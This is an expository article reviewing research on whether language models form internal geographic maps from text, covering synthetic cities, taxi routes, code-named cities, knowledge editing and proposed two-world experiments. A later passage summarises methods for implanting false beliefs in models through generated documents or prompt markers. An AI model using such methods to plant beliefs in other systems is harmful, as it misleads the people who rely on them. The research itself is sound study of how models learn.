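By the same reasoning, a single false statement about a city should hardly change the city's position on the map. Suppose "Madrid" and "Poland" occur together in 1,000 passages, and someone adds the sentence "Madrid is in Poland". The count rises to 1,001, while Madrid's co-occurrences with "Toledo", "Pyrenees" and thousands of other words stay the same. Moving Madrid on the map would require changing a large share of those counts too. A theory of word embeddings doesn't rule out that a large language model might still memorise the false sentence and repeat it when asked, even while its map had Madrid in Spain.

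### Text written from an invented map

Rewriting everything written about a real city is impractical, but a computer can generate consistent text about an invented one. For *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) scattered 1,024 places at random over a 100-by-100-kilometre square. They gave the places code names and generated sentences stating the distance and direction from one place to another. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small existing model, further on these sentences, which never included coordinates.

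Before this training, a nonlinear probe could not locate the places. Its R² was −0.01 for one coordinate and −0.10 for the other, and its average error was 39 kilometres. After training on 80 per cent of the pairs of places, R² rounded to 1.00 for both coordinates and the average error was 1.2 kilometres. With 40 per cent of the pairs, the average error was still only 2.1 kilometres.

Because the places were random and had code names, the model must have learned their positions from the new text, not from spelling or its earlier training. If the random draw had come out differently, the sentences would have been different, and very likely the map would have been too. This is an especially clear case of a positive total effect. But ordinary writers don't state the distance and bearing between hundreds of thousands of pairs of places, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from ideal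 text but provides little evidence of how much real text conveys.

The same world can also produce quite different maps, depending on which kinds of fact the text contains. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small models from scratch on facts computed from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, identified only by code names. There were seven kinds of fact, including the distance between two cities, the angle between cities, and whether two line segments crossed. Training on distances alone arranged the cities in threads, while training on angles alone arranged them in a sheet. Models trained on two or three kinds of fact developed much more similar maps, even when they had no kind of fact in common.

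Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, by training an existing model further on text about them. A model trained further on angles could also answer other kinds of question about Atlantis, but one trained further on distances could answer only distance questions. Among models trained on two kinds of fact, a probe fitted to the old cities misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much when one of the two was distances. Yet when Park included Atlantis from the start, the probe located its cities as well as any others, so their location in the Atlantic did not cause the error. New text can therefore change a model's answers without adding the new cities to its existing map.

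*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) used a similar set of 5,175 cities, but in one version no training sentence related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. Lima and Lagos were still a definite distance apart in this world, but no sentence depended on that distance. The models learned two separate maps, and the text only weakly constrained how these fitted together. Later training on the missing sentences mixed the two maps without joining them properly, and none of 25 runs scored above the failure range on a new task that used cities from both groups.

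### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Sentences about distance and direction make a map fairly easy to learn, but a list of turns contains much less explicit geography. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on routes through Manhattan, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as north, north-west, east. They used the same streets for three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with distances altered to imitate traffic, and random walks.

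Between 96 and 99 per cent of the models' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of those from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest. The researchers generated 6,400 routes with the random-walk model and drew the streets that those routes would require. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate gave a much more accurate map, so occasional errors didn't explain the map's flaws.

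Detours caused further failures. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each model's turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. With 1 per cent of turns replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 0.99 to 0.66, and with 10 per cent it fell to 0.06. The random-walk model did much better. Its share of valid routes was 0.93 with half the turns replaced and 0.51 with three-quarters replaced. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the true street map.

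That conclusion no longer holds for the random-walk model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an internal map in its activations from which they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Editing the activations showed that the model used its record of where the taxi was. When the researchers changed that record to put the taxi at a different intersection, next to its destination, the model chose the correct turn from the new position more than half the time for 94 per cent of the intersections they could test.

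The failures occurred mostly because the model lost track of the taxi's location. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. On long routes far from the destination, which were rare in training, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for another can become dominant. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that other intersection but illegal at the taxi's actual location. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern, the share of routes without illegal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. So a drawing based on a model's mistakes can look incoherent even if the map inside the model is good.

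By the same measure, only 12.7 per cent of intersections were identifiable in the model trained on shortest paths, and 17.1 per cent in the one trained on altered shortest paths. The altered-paths model is the same size as the random-walk model and was trained on routes through the same streets. Its training text was smaller, at 1.7 billion word fragments against 4.7 billion, so the kind of route may not account for the whole gap. Still, changing the text without changing the city made a large difference to the map.

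Even in the good map, intersections that allow the same turns have the most similar activations, and distance on the ground has a weaker effect. That makes sense for a model trained to predict the next turn. The pattern could support the view that such maps represent text, since the legal turns are the possible next words, but which turns are legal is also a fact about the streets.

### A city known only by its distances

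The places in these experiments were new to the models, but in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave code names such as "City 50337" to five cities that a model already knew: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They generated statements of each city's distance and direction from other cities, with some noise added. One distance places a city somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third shows which is correct. The researchers used only comparison cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't identify a city just from its neighbours.

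The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each code name. None of these statements named the city the code name stood for or mentioned food. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. They could also often pick the local food out of a list that included food from neighbouring countries.

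Each copy learned all five code names at once, so comparing the names serves as a small test of whether the model's answers follow the text. The code names are arbitrary, and only the distances and directions connect one of them to Paris and another to Tokyo. If the statements for "City 50337" had given Tokyo's distances, the model would presumably have called it Tokyo. The answer was determined by the text, which in turn depended on the real city's location.

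This success seems to conflict with Park's result that distances failed to put Atlantis on the map. One likely reason is that Paris was already on the map. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the task with Gemma 3 12B, an open model. Adding a single learned list of numbers to the activation for a code name worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that the model already represents the real city and that training connects the code name to that representation. For an empty point in the Atlantic, there would be no existing representation to connect. Park's study and Treutlein's also used very different models, and Treutlein and colleagues supplied directions as well as distances, so this explanation needs a direct test.

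### Telling a model that a place has moved

Changing the prompt takes much less work than changing the training text. A researcher can write that Madrid and Warsaw have traded places, then check whether the model's map changes for the rest of the conversation. This tests only sensitivity to the input.

Models can build a new layout from a prompt, as they did with Wurgaft and colleagues' grid of arbitrary words. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave four open models similar prompts, and the activations again came to match the layout. When the models had to continue the list of words immediately, they usually named a neighbouring position correctly. They did much worse when a few formatting markers came between the list and the answer, even though the activations matched the layout just as well.

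In a second task, the models had to apply a rule, such as "go two squares down", after seeing some examples. They scored about 40 per cent at best on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some scored over 75 per cent, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. Leading reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better but were still unreliable. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) likewise found that a model's activations contained spatial information that affected its answers but was fragile and short-lived.

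A prompt about Madrid would also have to compete with everything the model learned in training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept false facts placed between special markers in the prompt. This worked better than stating the facts to the original model. However, when challenged repeatedly, these models gave up the false facts more readily than models trained on documents about a false fact.

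To test the map itself, researchers could fit a probe on ordinary prompts, tell the model about the swap, and apply the same probe to the word "Madrid" later in the conversation. If the probe placed Madrid in Poland, the prompt would have moved it on the map. If the probe still placed Madrid in Spain but the model gave correct directions to the new site, the model must have stored the new location in some other form.

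### Editing a location

Knowledge editing replaces a fact stored in a trained model by changing some of its weights. Edits often fail to spread to related facts, which limits their use for changing a city's location in the model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found that their edits worked in only one direction. A model stored "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same fact stated the other way round, so changing both took two edits.

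*AlphaEdit* (2024) reports a test in which several methods edited GPT2-XL to place Lower Assam, a region of India, in Romania. The model then had to continue a sentence about how to get there. With one method, it described a route through Romania, Hungary and Greece. With the AlphaEdit method, it recommended staying in "Bari, the capital of Romania", although Bari is in Italy. With a third, it produced a string of words about seas. The new location had some influence on the first two answers, but none of the three gives usable directions.

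The other example describes an impossible location. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports a test that edited four facts about Imo State, Nigeria. The new facts put it in Merthyr Tydfil, in Wales, with the French city of Metz as its capital, and at latitude 48 and longitude 17, which is near Bratislava if both figures are positive. After one method's edits, the model answered that Imo State was in Poland. The paper's own method produced the intended answer, Merthyr Tydfil. That is a success if each fact is treated as a separate sentence to replace, but no map could fit all four facts, so the test can't show whether the region moved on the model's internal map.

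A proper test would replace the location with a consistent alternative and then check distances, neighbours, the weather and the internal map. It should also check unedited places, because the edit may damage them too. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi et al., 2024) used synthetic data to study how editing facts can break up the geometry of a model's representations.

Training on many new documents is closer to what would happen if a city really moved. In *Believe It or Not*, a 2025 study of implanted facts, researchers trained models on generated documents that treated a false fact as true. The training worked better when the documents stated the fact directly and agreed with one another. It mattered much less whether they looked realistic or came from credible sources. An experiment that relocates Madrid should therefore use timetables and weather reports that all agree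 with the new site, even if they look unrealistic.

### Systems whose inputs follow the world

Many chatbots can now search the web. For these, there is a second route from the cities to the activations:

positions of the cities → current web pages → prompt → activations

If Madrid moved today, people would write about it, and a search could bring the news into the model's prompt without retraining. The weights would still contain the old map, and the model might not use the new information properly. To keep the activations the same, the thought experiment would have to freeze the search results as well as the training text. A model with search isn't permanently out of date, though it still learns about Madrid only from what people write.

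Experiments can also use photographs, which don't depend on what people write. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) describes a model trained on views from walks through a reconstructed city block, without being told where each view came from. The street layout appeared in the strongest patterns of its activations. Rearranging the buildings would change the views, even if the written descriptions stayed the same. But an experimenter can falsify images too. *GeoCloak* (2026) presents a method for hiding a photograph's location from models that try to guess it, by removing, replacing or adding small clues such as signs and logos. The place stays the same while the evidence about it changes, as in a forged corpus.

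Holding the text fixed is informative when the world can affect the model by a direct route. Yang and Park built such a route by feeding each city's true coordinates into the network alongside its name throughout training. They fed another set of models shuffled coordinates, which gave each city a consistent but wrong position. The sentences described the true layout in both cases. On the new task that combined cities from the two groups, the models with true coordinates scored 0.90 and those with shuffled coordinates scored 0.17, the same as models with no coordinates. Changing only the coordinates therefore had a large effect, whereas in a text-only model the controlled direct effect is zero by construction.

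### Training models on text from two simulated worlds

Xia and colleagues used one invented layout, and Park added cities without moving any. The natural next step is to train models on two worlds with the same cities in different places. Park's framework already allows this, because the same rules can recompute every fact after a city moves.

Researchers could begin with a world of 1,000 code-named places in random positions. They could then create a second world by swapping the positions of half the places in pairs, with the members of each pair far enough apart that the swap changes which places are neighbours. One program would write a corpus for each world, using the same sentence patterns and the same sequence of names, so that only the stated facts differ. The researchers would then train a model on each corpus from the same random seed and compare distances between its activations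 with distances in each world. Training a new probe for each model would be less useful, because the probe could score highly without showing which layout the model had learned.

If learning were perfect, each map would match the layout its own text described and fit the other layout poorly, as in the Madrid and Warsaw example.

In a control condition, the program would ignore the coordinates and generate random distances, using the same random numbers for both worlds. The two corpora would then be identical, and so would the maps. The text would stay the same because it never depended on the cities, not because anyone stipulated that it should. Together with the main comparison, this would distinguish a corpus that contains geographic information from one that doesn't.

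The researchers could also mix the corpora. If 1 per cent of the sentences about a place came from the second world, its position on the map should hardly change. Raising the share in steps would show how much false text it takes to move a place, and whether the place drifts or jumps. The researchers could also compare false sentences that agree with one another with sentences that are false at random, to test whether consistency matters as much for a map as it does for implanted facts.

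An experiment that fine-tuned models to learn about moved cities would need many seeds, each used in both worlds, rather than a single pair of models, because results can vary widely between seeds. Yang and Park trained 278 models that differed only in their random seeds. The models predicted their training text almost equally well, but after fine-tuning their scores on the new task ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 models, or 5.4 per cent, scored 0.30 or more. At that rate, the chance that none of ten models would score that high is 0.946¹⁰, or about 57 per cent.

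The same design could help with Williams's proposed test of which match a model uses. In a simulated world, researchers could make distance and word statistics differ as much as they liked, by putting distant places in the same country and nearby places in different ones, and by choosing how often each pair of names occurs together. They could then run the test separately on sentences about travel and sentences about government.
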